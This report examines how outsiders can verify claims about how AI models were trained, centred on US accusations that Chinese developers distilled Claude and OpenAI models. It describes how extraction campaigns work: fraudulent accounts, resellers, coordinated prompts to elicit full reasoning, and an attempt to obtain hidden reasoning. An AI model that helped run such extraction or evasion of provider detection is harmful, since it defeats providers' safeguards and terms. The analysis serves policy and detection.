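# Verifying claims about how a foreign AI model was trained

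## What is being claimed, and how a model is trained

An AI model's training provenance consists of the data, computing power, and chips its developer used to train it, and any earlier models whose outputs it was trained on. Companies and governments now make public claims about provenance across borders, but outsiders can seldom check them because most of the evidence is on the developer's machines.

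Some of these claims come from developers describing their own work. In its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the Chinese company DeepSeek put the cost of training its V3 model at $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per hour for each Nvidia chip. The company said this figure covers only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments.

Governments also make claims about foreign developers. On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the top technology official in the White House, accused the Beijing company Moonshot AI of building its new model, Kimi K3, with the help of outputs taken from Claude Fable 5, a model made by the US developer Anthropic. He also said that Moonshot had used advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand (Chiacu, Reuters). Kratsios offered no public evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3, according to *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot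 AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026).

### The steps of training

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion of them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, according to Moonshot's technical report *Kimi K3* (2026). Training is the process of setting these numbers. They start as random values, which the developer's computers adjust in many small steps.

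The longest stage is pre-training. The developer gathers a very large amount of text, much of it from the web, and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The program adjusts every weight slightly to lower the penalty, then repeats the process with the next batch of text. DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 96% of the chip hours in its published account.

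After pre-training, a model continues text well but answers questions badly. The developer therefore fine-tunes it by running the same adjustment procedure on a much smaller set of example questions with good answers. DeepSeek used about 1.5 million examples to fine-tune V3.

Then comes reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own answers and the training program rewards the better ones. DeepSeek described a pure case of it in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). To train a model named R1-Zero, the company had it write 16 answers to each question. A simple program rewarded each answer for a correct final result and a correct format, with no judgment of the reasoning in between. The algorithm then turned each reward *r* into an "advantage", which is the reward minus the average of the group, divided by the group's standard deviation:

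A = (r − mean) / std

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and four of the sixteen answers are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely, but limits how much the model can change in one step. Over 10,400 steps, R1-Zero's score on a hard American school mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

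Reinforcement learning of this kind needs no text from any other model, so skill at long chains of reasoning is not by itself a sign that a developer copied it from a rival. However, R1-Zero started from the pre-trained version of V3, so if V3's pre-training data included text from an outside model, R1-Zero would have inherited whatever V3 gained from it.

Output from other models can enter at every stage of training. Chatbots have written a good deal of the web, so a developer that crawls web pages will collect some of their text without looking for it. Developers add such text on purpose during fine-tuning. For V3, DeepSeek generated reasoning examples with an internal version of R1 and other examples with the older DeepSeek-V2.5, whose answers human annotators checked. During reinforcement learning, another model can act as a judge. No simple rule can score a reply to a request for advice,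 so for R1 DeepSeek had V3 compare 66,000 pairs of answers and used the results to train a separate model that assigns the rewards. If a rival's model were the judge, it would pass on its preferences but leave almost none of its text in the training data.

Training a model takes computing power, or compute. Engineers measure it in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, or more loosely in chip hours, which are informative only if the chip's speed is known. Developers link thousands of specialised chips, mostly Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), to share the work. DeepSeek reported a cluster of 2,048 H800s, a version of an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, so the choice of chip is a legal matter as well as a technical one.

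After training, the developer decides who gets the weights. An open-weight model is one that anybody can download and run. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) notes that DeepSeek released R1 this way, under a licence that lets others use it freely and build on it, but did not release the training data. The weights of a closed model stay on the developer's servers, and customers use the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send text to the servers and receive the model's reply. The provider of a closed model can therefore log every request, while the developer of an open-weight model has no record of what people do with their copies.

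### Distillation

Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model (the teacher). Google researchers developed the original technique in 2015 for image and speech recognition, according to *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026). Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, leads the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. In the 2015 version, the student learned to match the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible answer. The common form today is simpler. The developer sends the teacher many prompts, collects the written replies, usually discards the bad ones, and fine-tunes the student on the rest. Anyone who can send the teacher prompts can do this without access to its weights.

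DeepSeek measured the benefit of learning from R1 by fine-tuning two versions of DeepSeek-V2.5, one on ordinary short worked answers and the other on data from models that had learned from R1. The second version scored 83.2% on a set of 500 mathematics problems, against 74.6% for the first, and 37.4% on a coding test, against 31.1%. Its mathematics answers were also nearly twice as long, so it had picked up some of R1's style as well as its skill.

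Here teacher and student belonged to the same company, and nobody objects to that. Large developers routinely distil their best models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. Toner gives the example of Google's Gemini Flash models, and DeepSeek did the same with R1. Moonshot trained nine specialist versions of Kimi K3 by reinforcement learning and then distilled them into one model, according to research notes that an outside reader of the *Kimi K3* report posted online. Nobody disputes that K3 is a distilled model, but there is a dispute over whether Claude was among its teachers.

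Distilling someone else's open model is usually lawful too, subject to its licence. Fortune (2026) reported that the American laboratory Thinking Machines used Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5 to generate early fine-tuning data for its Inkling model, released in July 2026. In *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital complains that a Western company may distil a Chinese open model but may not use GPT or Claude outputs in the same way. It argues for a licensed way to distil American models.

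The American accusations concern harvesting a closed model's outputs to build a competitor. The leading US companies forbid this in their terms of service, so Toner describes it as a breach of contract. Whether it also amounts to taking trade secrets is less settled. Academics routinely distil from the same models, and the companies mostly tolerate it as long as the result does not compete with them. Extraction campaigns differ in their organisation and volume, and often in their concealment. Just Security, a law and policy journal, describes fraudulent accounts and infrastructure built to evade detection. Three US security agencies made the same distinction in a joint advisory of September 2026. They called distillation "a legitimate and useful technique in AI research" but accused Chinese companies of abusing it on an industrial scale, as Kobie (2026) reported in *What is AI distillation?*.

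Distillation cannot copy a whole model. That requires the file of weights, which probably runs to several terabytes for today's leading models, and stealing it is a different act that calls for different evidence. Toner says distillation can let a developer shorten or skip parts of the work. Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its models to three Chinese companies. At an assumed 1,000 tokens each, that is roughly 16 billion tokens, or about 0.1 per cent of V3's pre-training text, though 16 million examples is also about ten times the size of V3's whole fine-tuning set. Data on this scale could hardly replace pre-training, but it could matter a great deal in the training that follows. Toner thinks the public evidence does not settle how much it did matter, and she doubts that distillation is the main reason Chinese developers keep close behind American ones.

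### Four kinds of claim

Claims about provenance fall into four kinds, and the evidence for each lies in different hands.

Claims about data and teacher models concern what went into the training files. Examples are Kratsios's charge that K3 learned from Fable and DeepSeek's statement that R1-Zero learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone. The developer holds the best evidence, which is the files and the code that prepared them. If the alleged teacher is a closed model, its provider also has logs of the prompts and the accounts that sent them, but these don't show what happened to the replies afterward. Any reseller or proxy service that passed the traffic along will have its own records. Everyone else has only the released weights, if there are any, and whatever the developer chooses to publish. Nobody can simply read the training text from the weights, and how much developers publish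 varies even within one company. Moonshot wrote in *Kimi K2* (2025) that it had pre-trained that model on 15.5 trillion tokens, but K3's page at NVIDIA lists the size of the text data, and how Moonshot collected and labelled it, as undisclosed.

Claims about compute and cost cover how much arithmetic a training run took and how much money was spent on it. The developer has the job records and the bills, and if it rented the chips, the data centre's operator has usage records as well. Outsiders can check these claims more easily than claims about data, because they can roughly estimate the arithmetic from a model's published size and the length of its training text. Deciding what to count is often harder. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported that DeepSeek's figure of $294,000 for R1 comes on top of roughly $6 million for the model underneath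 it. The same project can therefore look cheap or fairly expensive without anyone stating a false number.

Claims about chips concern which chips a developer used, where they were, and whether it obtained them lawfully. A speaker may know one of these without the others. Kratsios said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used them in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", so he hedged only the claim about training. Moonshot had not said what hardware it used for K3, though it is a partner of the Chinese chipmaker Huawei (Fortune, 2026). Evidence about chips is the most widely scattered, since chip makers, server resellers, data centre operators, customs offices and export-licensing officials may each hold some of it. Intelligence services may have some too, so a foreign government can know more about a company's chips than about its training data. Proving that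 a developer used certain chips would not settle whether it obtained them lawfully, which depends on who bought them, where they went and under what licence. When a senior US official said in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Nvidia's most advanced chip, Reuters reported only that this could be a violation of export controls.

Negative claims take the form "we did not use X". DeepSeek has said that V3 learned from naturally occurring web data and that the company had not intentionally used synthetic data generated by OpenAI, according to Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek*. The word "intentionally" leaves open the possibility that V3 learned from ChatGPT's text on crawled web pages. After the charge against Moonshot, China's Commerce Ministry went further, denying that Chinese companies had distilled American models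 at all and adding that distillation is common in both countries, according to CSET's summary in its translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. The two statements are compatible, because a company can distil its own models or open ones, but only the denial addresses the accusation.

The developer holds nearly all the evidence about a negative claim, such as a denial that K3 was trained on Claude's answers. A single file of those answers in K3's training data would refute the denial. To confirm it, the developer would have to show everything that went into the model and convince a sceptic that nothing was left out. The logs of the alleged teacher's provider are of limited help, because even if they contain no suspicious traffic, the developer may have bought the outputs from somebody else.

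### Prover and verifier

The prover is the party whose claim is being tested, and the verifier is the party testing it. In the dispute over DeepSeek's training cost, DeepSeek is the prover, and the verifier might be an investor, a rival or a foreign government.

The Kimi K3 dispute contains two claims, each with a different prover and verifier. When Kratsios says "we have information" that Moonshot distilled Fable, the US government is the prover. The verifiers include the other governments that Washington wants to persuade. In April 2026 the State Department had already ordered a worldwide effort to draw attention to such practices by Chinese companies. When Beijing denies the charge, the Chinese side is the prover and Washington is the verifier. China's Commerce Ministry is then in the odd position of vouching for a private company's training records.

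Both provers have reasons to withhold evidence even if their claims are true. American officials may want to protect intelligence sources, and Anthropic's logs also contain customer data. Moonshot has training methods to protect. Toner points out that algorithmic secrets, the private know-how behind a model's design and training, often fit in a few sentences, so even a brief look at a company's records could reveal one.

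## What it takes for a claim to count as verified

In 2007 a panel of government experts, including officials from the United States, China and Russia, agreed on a definition of verification for arms treaties. Their report, printed in the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Verification in all its aspects* (2008), describes it as collecting and analysing information to judge whether a party is complying with its obligations.

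That wording applies only where there is an obligation, and no treaty governs how Moonshot trains its models. The AI claims that need checking are usually statements of fact. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* therefore omits the obligation and refers to one party's ability to attest to the actions of another. Read literally, this would count an official's vouching for a secret file as verification.

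For training provenance, a claim should count as verified for a particular verifier only when that verifier has checked it against evidence that would probably look different if the claim were false, and that the prover could not easily have faked or hand-picked. For example, anyone can check that DeepSeek's $5.576 million cost figure for V3 equals 2.788 million chip hours at $2 each, but only DeepSeek's own records show whether the chips ran for that long.

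### Monitoring, attribution, disclosure and judgement

*Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), treats monitoring as the means of obtaining information for verification. States monitor routinely, with or without an agreement. Anthropic is monitoring when it counts the requests arriving at its servers, but the count alone does not prove anything about K3.

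Attribution means establishing who did something. If Anthropic traces thousands of accounts to Moonshot, it has attributed the querying, but somebody still has to show that the replies went into K3's training data. Conversely, a test of K3's weights might show that the model learned from Claude's text without showing who collected it.

Disclosure means that a party publishes information about itself. It gives a verifier something to check, but the Scientific Advisory Board warns that self-reporting by AI developers does not replace outside oversight.

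Someone then has to decide whether a finding amounts to a violation. The 2007 panel left this decision to states, even where an international body does the checking. *Verification Without a Treaty* (Patton and Podvig, 2025) calls verification "a deeply political process" and notes that the same facts can lead to a public accusation or to quiet consultations, depending on the politics of the moment. Even if everyone agreed that K3's fine-tuning data contained a million of Claude's answers, Washington and Beijing could still disagree about whether that was theft, a breach of contract or normal practice.

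### "We have information"

Kratsios's statement that "we have information" may rest on excellent intelligence, but nobody can tell from the statement. Shen (2026) reported the next day, in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, that researchers had complained about the missing evidence. Private knowledge can justify a government's own decisions, but it verifies the claim for others only to the extent that they trust the government.

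Publishing everything would not remove the need for trust. According to a book on verification from SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, most people could not assess the monitoring technology even with full information. Most people could not assess server logs or statistical tests on model weights either. A realistic standard is that a competent third party with no stake in the result can examine the evidence and reach its own conclusion. An accuser can also share its evidence more narrowly, with the accused, allies or a neutral body, and each disclosure adds to the number of parties for whom the claim could count as verified.

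### How much a positive test proves

Evidence about provenance is rarely conclusive, so a verifier needs a way to measure its strength. Take a test that examines a released model and either flags it as distilled from a certain rival or clears it. A false positive is a flag on a model whose developer did no such thing. A false negative is a clean result for a model that the developer did distil from that rival. Suppose the test flags 90% of distilled models and 5% of the others. Dividing one rate by the other gives the likelihood ratio of a flag:

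LR = 0.90 / 0.05 = 18

The test is 18 times as likely to flag a distilled model as any other model. This does not make a flagged model 18 times as likely to be distilled as not. That depends also on the base rate, meaning how common distillation from this rival is among comparable models. The verifier's estimate before the test, called the prior, should reflect it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, combines the two:

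odds after the test = odds before the test × LR

With a prior of 20%, the odds start at 0.20/0.80 = 0.25. Multiplying by 18 gives 4.5, a probability of 4.5/5.5, or about 82%. With a prior of 2%, the same multiplication raises the odds from about 0.02 to 0.37, a probability of about 27%.

Out of 1,000 models with a 2% base rate of distillation, 20 are distilled and 980 are not. The test flags 18 of the 20 but also 49 of the 980, so 49 of the 67 flagged models are not distilled.

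Two governments can therefore read the same result and still disagree widely. An official who was 70% confident in the accusation beforehand becomes about 98% confident, while a sceptic who was 2% confident still thinks it is probably false. For the sceptic to reach 95% confidence, a test that catches 90% of distilled models would need a false positive rate of about one in a thousand.

A second positive result, from a test with the same error rates, would also raise the sceptic's confidence from 27% to about 87%, as long as the two tests' errors are independent. If the same thing can cause false positives in both, such as chatbot text that a developer's crawler picked up from the web, the second result adds little.

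An accuser who checks an innocent model against 20 possible teacher models, with a 5% chance of a false flag each time, has a 64% chance of getting at least one false flag if the errors are independent. A flag from such a search therefore deserves much less weight than a flag from a single test that the accuser chose in advance.

The error rates are uncertain. To measure false positives, a tester needs models that did not learn from the rival, and outsiders can rarely be sure of that. False negatives depend on how hard the developer tries to hide the training. If the developer rewrites the rival's answers before training on them, the test may catch 10% of such models instead of 90%. A clean result would then lower a 20% prior only to about 19%.

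### Why it is harder to prove that something did not happen

One genuine file could refute the denial over K3, but confirming the denial takes the complete set of training files and a reason to believe that the set is complete. Arms control offers some encouragement. Podvig, Snyder and Wan argue in *Evidence of absence* that inspectors can confirm that a site holds no nuclear weapons without seeing sensitive weapons data, because an empty bunker has no warhead designs to protect. But they found that nobody had fully and directly verified any past removal of nuclear weapons, including the Soviet withdrawal from the Warsaw Pact countries. Observers inferred the removals from the departure of missiles and other delivery systems, or from circumstantial evidence.

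Patton and Podvig describe how a state could prove that something is absent without inspectors. In their example, a state promises to load at most 100 of its 300 missile silos. It publishes a list of all 300 and a coded list of the 200 it says are empty. Each coded entry is a hash, a short string computed from the original entry that commits the state to it without revealing it. Every six months a public source of random numbers, such as a lottery, selects one of the 200 entries. The state reveals which silo it is and shows it empty to commercial satellites a day later, which leaves too little time to remove a missile.

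If the state secretly loaded 150 silos, at least 50 of its 200 entries would be false. Each draw would then have at least a one in four chance of hitting a false entry, and ten draws would have about a 94% chance of hitting at least one.

The scheme works because silos are large, fixed and visible from space, so outsiders can check that the list of 300 is complete. They can't check a list of training files in the same way. A developer could publish hashes of a million files and open whichever ones a lottery picked, but the lottery would never pick a file that had been left off the list. Compute accounting, which adds up all the work that the developer's chips did, could narrow this gap by showing that no capacity was left over for hidden training. Distillation would be hard to detect this way, though, because fine-tuning on a rival's answers takes little computing power compared with pre-training.

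The wording of a denial also affects how easily it can be checked. UNIDIR's handbook explains that negotiators of the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty preferred a total ban partly because it was easier to verify, since any missile found would be a violation. "We used no Claude text" would be similarly easy to refute, but a developer that crawls the web could hardly promise it. DeepSeek's denial that it intentionally used OpenAI's data is easier to make truthfully but much harder to check, because it depends on what the staff intended.

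### Proof and secrecy

The verifier's dilemma is that the records that would settle a claim are often the ones their owner has most reason to protect. An inspector can see that a bunker is empty without learning any secrets, but a verifier checking that a training set contains none of a rival's text has to search data full of the developer's own secrets. Arms inspectors handle part of the problem with managed access, which lets the host cover equipment or switch off computers that have no bearing on the treaty. This helps when the secrets are separate from the evidence, but in training data they are mostly the same.

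An accuser that publishes its evidence can make future violations harder to detect. If Anthropic published the exact patterns it used to detect an extraction campaign, the people running the next one would avoid them, and the detection rate would fall. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) similarly argues that verifiers may need to keep their tests secret, because a prover who knows them can prepare a model to pass.

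Harack proposes that both sides inspect a program, which then runs on the prover's private data and gives the verifier only the result. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined have demonstrated a version of this. Harack thinks that current hardware protections are probably good enough for commercial models but would not rely on them against a determined effort by the United States or China. The prover could also run the program on a cleaned-up copy of its data, unless it committed to its files during training.

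### Two difficult cases

A developer could publish its weights, code, settings, saved intermediate versions and all of its training text, and verifiers might still be unable to repeat the run exactly. They might not be able to afford it. Even those who could would get slightly different weights, because thousands of chips working in parallel do not always add numbers in the same order, and the order affects the rounding.

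Anyone could check much of what this developer claims by counting the tokens, searching the text for a rival's answers and confirming that the code runs. These checks would not verify that the model learned only from this data, because the developer could also have trained it on a private file. UNIDIR's handbook warns of a similar problem in arms control, where a cheating state may use the inspection system to obtain a false "clean bill of health".

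A claim about a training run could be verified even though nobody can repeat the run. Nobody can repeat the dismantling of France's plants for making weapons-grade nuclear material, yet according to Patton and Podvig, the observers France invited to watch got sufficient assurance. Patton and Podvig also consider it certain that the United States removed nuclear weapons from its surface ships in the 1990s. That pledge included no inspections, but American military planning and purchasing are open enough for any observer to tell. They have much less confidence in the matching Russian pledge. Our imaginary developer lacks evidence of this kind, produced by other people or for other purposes, that would contradict it if it had hidden a file.

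The opposite case is an accuser who is right but cannot show why. The American charge against Russia's 9M729 cruise missile comes close. The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Obama administration raised its concerns with Moscow from 2013, and Russia repeatedly denied a violation. Washington privately gave Russia many details, including the coordinates of the tests and the names of the companies involved, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018). The public learned the missile's name only in late 2017 and further details a year later, according to a separate Congressional Research Service summary.

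The American case was hard to make partly because the treaty allowed Russia to test a missile from a fixed launcher on land if it did not intend to base the missile there (The Diplomat, 2018). According to the United States, Russia flew the 9M729 beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher and then tested the same missile over shorter distances from a mobile one. To show this, the United States had to prove that both sets of flights involved the same missile. It did not publish how it had tracked them, and an analysis in The Insider concluded that nobody could verify the American claim from unclassified data.

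Russia had to prove a negative, that its missile could not reach the banned range. It offered to display the missile and demonstrate this, but Washington replied that an inspection would not be enough and demanded the missile's destruction, Voice of America reported. Inspecting a parked missile does not reveal how far it can fly. By the time the United States left the treaty in 2019, it had verified the charge to its own satisfaction, but people outside the two governments still had to choose which one to believe.

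Better evidence arrived in 2025. Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025) quoted Ukraine's foreign minister saying that Russia had fired the 9M729 at his country. According to The Moscow Times (2025), a Ukrainian official said one missile flew more than 1,200 kilometres, and analysts reviewed images of debris marked 9M729. The debris identifies the missile, but the distance is a claim by a party to the war, and Russia was free to extend the missile's range after the treaty ended. The new evidence should still make a sceptic much more inclined to accept the American position, though it cannot show what happened in the disputed tests.

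## What company logs and published documents show

An accusation that a Chinese developer built its model by distilling an American one usually combines four claims. Somebody sent the American model a large number of suspicious queries, the accused developer was behind them, it trained its own model on the replies, and this training made a material difference. Each claim presupposes the ones before it, so the probability of the whole accusation is a product:

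P(accusation) = P(queries) × P(developer, given queries) × P(training, given both) × P(benefit, given all three)

Someone who puts these at 99%, 90%, 80% and 50% should give the whole accusation a probability of about 36%. The figures are invented, but the decline from first to last is realistic, because the American provider's logs give direct evidence about the queries and almost none about the benefit.

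### The queries

A provider such as Anthropic can record which account sent each request, how the account holder paid, the time, the prompt, the reply and the IP address (the network address the request came from). Requests also carry metadata, technical details that the customer's software attaches automatically.

The most detailed disclosure by a provider is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published in February 2026. The company reported about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek, all Chinese developers.

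That comes to about 700 exchanges per account, which is not much for a busy customer, so a provider has to compare accounts to find such a campaign. Anthropic saw DeepSeek's accounts sending identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times and sharing payment methods. It interpreted this as load balancing, in which one operator spreads its work over many accounts. Repeated prompts are another sign. In Anthropic's example, the user tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and to support its conclusions with complete reasoning. One such prompt looks harmless, but the pattern is clear when hundreds of coordinated accounts send variations of it tens of thousands of times.

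In June 2026 Anthropic reported similar traffic to US lawmakers. According to Lawfare, an American law and security journal, it said that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. The total was more exchanges than Anthropic had attributed to the other three companies together, but each account averaged only about 26 a day.

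*OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) describes a campaign to extract the model reasoning that OpenAI normally hides from customers. The campaign began at a low level on 1 July 2026. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI counted 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted one extraction pattern, an average of four each. By 28 July, when it shut the operation down, OpenAI had found 15,000 suspicious users. In February, according to Lawfare, Google had disclosed an attack of 100,000 queries on its Gemini model.

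These counts are hard to compare because the companies may not be counting the same thing. Anthropic did not define "exchange". If it counts every request a coding agent makes, and an agent makes 50 requests per task, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would amount to about 260,000 tasks.

Heavy, repetitive use can also have an innocent explanation, such as benchmarking. A company that tested Claude on thirty benchmarks of 5,000 questions each would send 150,000 prompts, as many as Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek. But benchmarking is an unlikely explanation for DeepSeek's prompts, because the tasks in them don't measure how good Claude is. The tasks were to imagine and write out the reasoning behind an already completed answer, grade answers against a rubric, and produce censorship-safe alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders.

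### Who sent them

Shared payments and synchronised timing can show that one operator runs many accounts without identifying the operator. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so developers there go through resellers, and a reseller may pay for all its accounts in the same way. One such network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Signs of coordination could therefore lead an investigator to the reseller but not to the customer doing the distillation.

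Anthropic named the developers on the basis of IP addresses, request metadata and "infrastructure indicators". In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched metadata from the Moonshot traffic to the public profiles of senior staff. It expressed high confidence in all three attributions. How confident an outsider should be depends on which details matched, and Anthropic did not publish them. A researcher's work email address would be much stronger evidence than a software setting that millions of people use.

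A match to an employee also doesn't show what the employee was doing. Staff at a rival AI company may use Claude to write code or to try it out. US agencies say that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, for its own software development, so some of the 13 million exchanges may have been ordinary work.

OpenAI has published less about its attributions. In February 2026 it told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs, Just Security reported. According to Caixin Global, a Chinese business news outlet, it also said most such activity came from China, with occasional traces from Russia. In September OpenAI blamed a "core cluster" of the July campaign on individuals working on behalf of Moonshot, but said it was unclear whether all the activity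 was related. Johnson noted that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for this, and the company told him it was withholding further information "for security reasons".

The US government backed the companies on 8 September 2026, when the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and listed models that each had allegedly targeted.

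The agencies added that this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* rightly distinguishes awareness from direction. The agencies inferred this awareness and presented no direct evidence of state coordination, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

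The advisory is only partly independent of the companies' own disclosures. For example, the agencies reported that MiniMax redirected its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours, but Anthropic had already published this in February, so it should not count as independent confirmation. Other details, such as the description of StepFun sharing pools of employee accounts, seem to come from elsewhere. The agencies also listed GPT-oss-20b among the models Moonshot had distilled. OpenAI's logs don't record use of this open-weight model when other people run it, so the agencies probably had another source for the claim. The open release also makes it odd to count the model among "restricted" American capabilities.

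The agencies advised providers to subtly degrade answers to suspected distillers without telling them. This makes false positives more harmful because, as The Next Web points out, a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and have no way to know.

### Interested accusers and unpublished logs

Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic used its February disclosure to argue for restricting China's access to chips. It said it was publishing "to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome", but it gave no account identifiers, IP addresses or dates that Moonshot could dispute or a third party could check. The one prompt it printed was an approximation.

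CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that American AI companies also face lawsuits from authors, artists and media organisations over their own training data. These lawsuits weaken the companies' moral complaint more than their factual claims. A lawsuit against a Chinese developer could test those claims, since the defendant could demand to see the logs. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property compliance told Caixin Global that American companies had chosen to lobby rather than sue because neither country's law clearly defines distillation.

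The accusers have good reasons not to publish their logs, since doing so would expose customers and help the next campaign avoid detection. Three competing providers reported extraction attempts in the same month, and Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, treat the three disclosures together as evidence of systematic campaigns. The agreement is some evidence, although all three companies would benefit from restrictions on Chinese rivals. Anthropic also shares technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and authorities, who can compare them with their own records. This is a real check, even though the public cannot repeat it.

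The Chinese side has mostly rejected the charge without addressing the details. The embassy in Washington called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI industry, and a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman spoke of "unfounded accusations", according to Lyngaas in *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. None of the six companies answered requests for comment, The Next Web reported. Their silence is weak evidence of guilt, because an accused company could hardly rebut a log it had not seen.

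### Whether the replies went into training

A provider's logs don't show what happens to a reply after it leaves the provider's servers, so that has to be inferred. The MiniMax case offers the best evidence for such an inference. Anthropic detected the campaign while it was running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and found that the timing was consistent with MiniMax's public product roadmap. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

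The switch shows that the operator wanted the newest Claude, but programmers who use Claude for ordinary work would want it too. The match with the roadmap is stronger evidence, since a developer collecting training data would have reason to query heavily before a launch and stop afterwards. Anthropic did not publish the traffic over time, so outsiders cannot judge how close the match was.

OpenAI was more careful in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which describes the July activity as "consistent with adversarial distillation" but does not claim that anyone trained on the replies. The traffic peaked after Kratsios had accused Moonshot of distilling Claude into Kimi K3, so much of it came too late to have been used to train that model.

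The American agencies stated outright that DeepSeek had used outputs from American models to train R1 and V3, but the dates they gave are inconsistent. They wrote that DeepSeek collected the data between late 2024 and mid-2025, and that R1 came out in early 2025. Their list of source models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which cannot have contributed to the original R1 because OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September.

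DeepSeek later updated both R1 and V3, and the agencies may have meant those versions, but that would not explain how DeepSeek could have queried Claude Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025. The Moonshot list has a smaller error. It names Google's image model twice, once as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and once by its nickname, Nano Banana. The main charge could still be true of other models on the lists, but these errors are a reason to give the details less weight, because readers who cannot see the underlying findings depend on the agencies' care.

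Published documents can fill the gap in logs, because researchers often state what they trained their models on. At the end of July 2026, Reuters reported on more than 80 Chinese papers and patents in an article that MyJoyOnline republished. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington, had analysed over 60 of the papers. Reuters found about two dozen more military-linked cases in the literature.

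In one paper, researchers from Unit 96941, a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit of the People's Liberation Army, described how they used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise sensitive military source code. They then trained a Chinese model on the summaries so that it could run entirely inside military networks. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for a model that classifies social media posts.

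These papers are strong evidence that the authors trained on the outputs of American models, since they had no obvious reason to name a model they had not used. But the systems were small, specialised tools built by military and university researchers, so the papers show little about how DeepSeek or Moonshot built their main models.

Not all 80 documents describe copying from an American model. In two of Reuters' examples, researchers used distillation to shrink image-recognition models for drones and other military hardware, and Reuters named no American teacher model in either case. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* makes the stronger claim that the Chinese literature documents a deliberate effort to distil the step-by-step reasoning of leading American models. Anthropic and OpenAI say the extraction campaigns targeted the same capability.

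In November, Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) drew on a wider range of sources, more than 300 academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents in all. The reporters concluded that Chinese organisations were finding increasingly sophisticated ways to train domestic models on the outputs of American models. Corporate disclosures and job notices give more direct evidence about commercial developers, but they need careful reading. For example, a company that advertises for distillation engineers may only want to make smaller versions of its own models.

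### Whether it made a difference

The scale of a distillation campaign measures how much effort a company put into collecting replies. That effort suggests that its managers expected a benefit, but they may have been wrong about its size. The "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns therefore do not establish the American agencies' claim that distillation is the "critical core" of how the six companies develop models.

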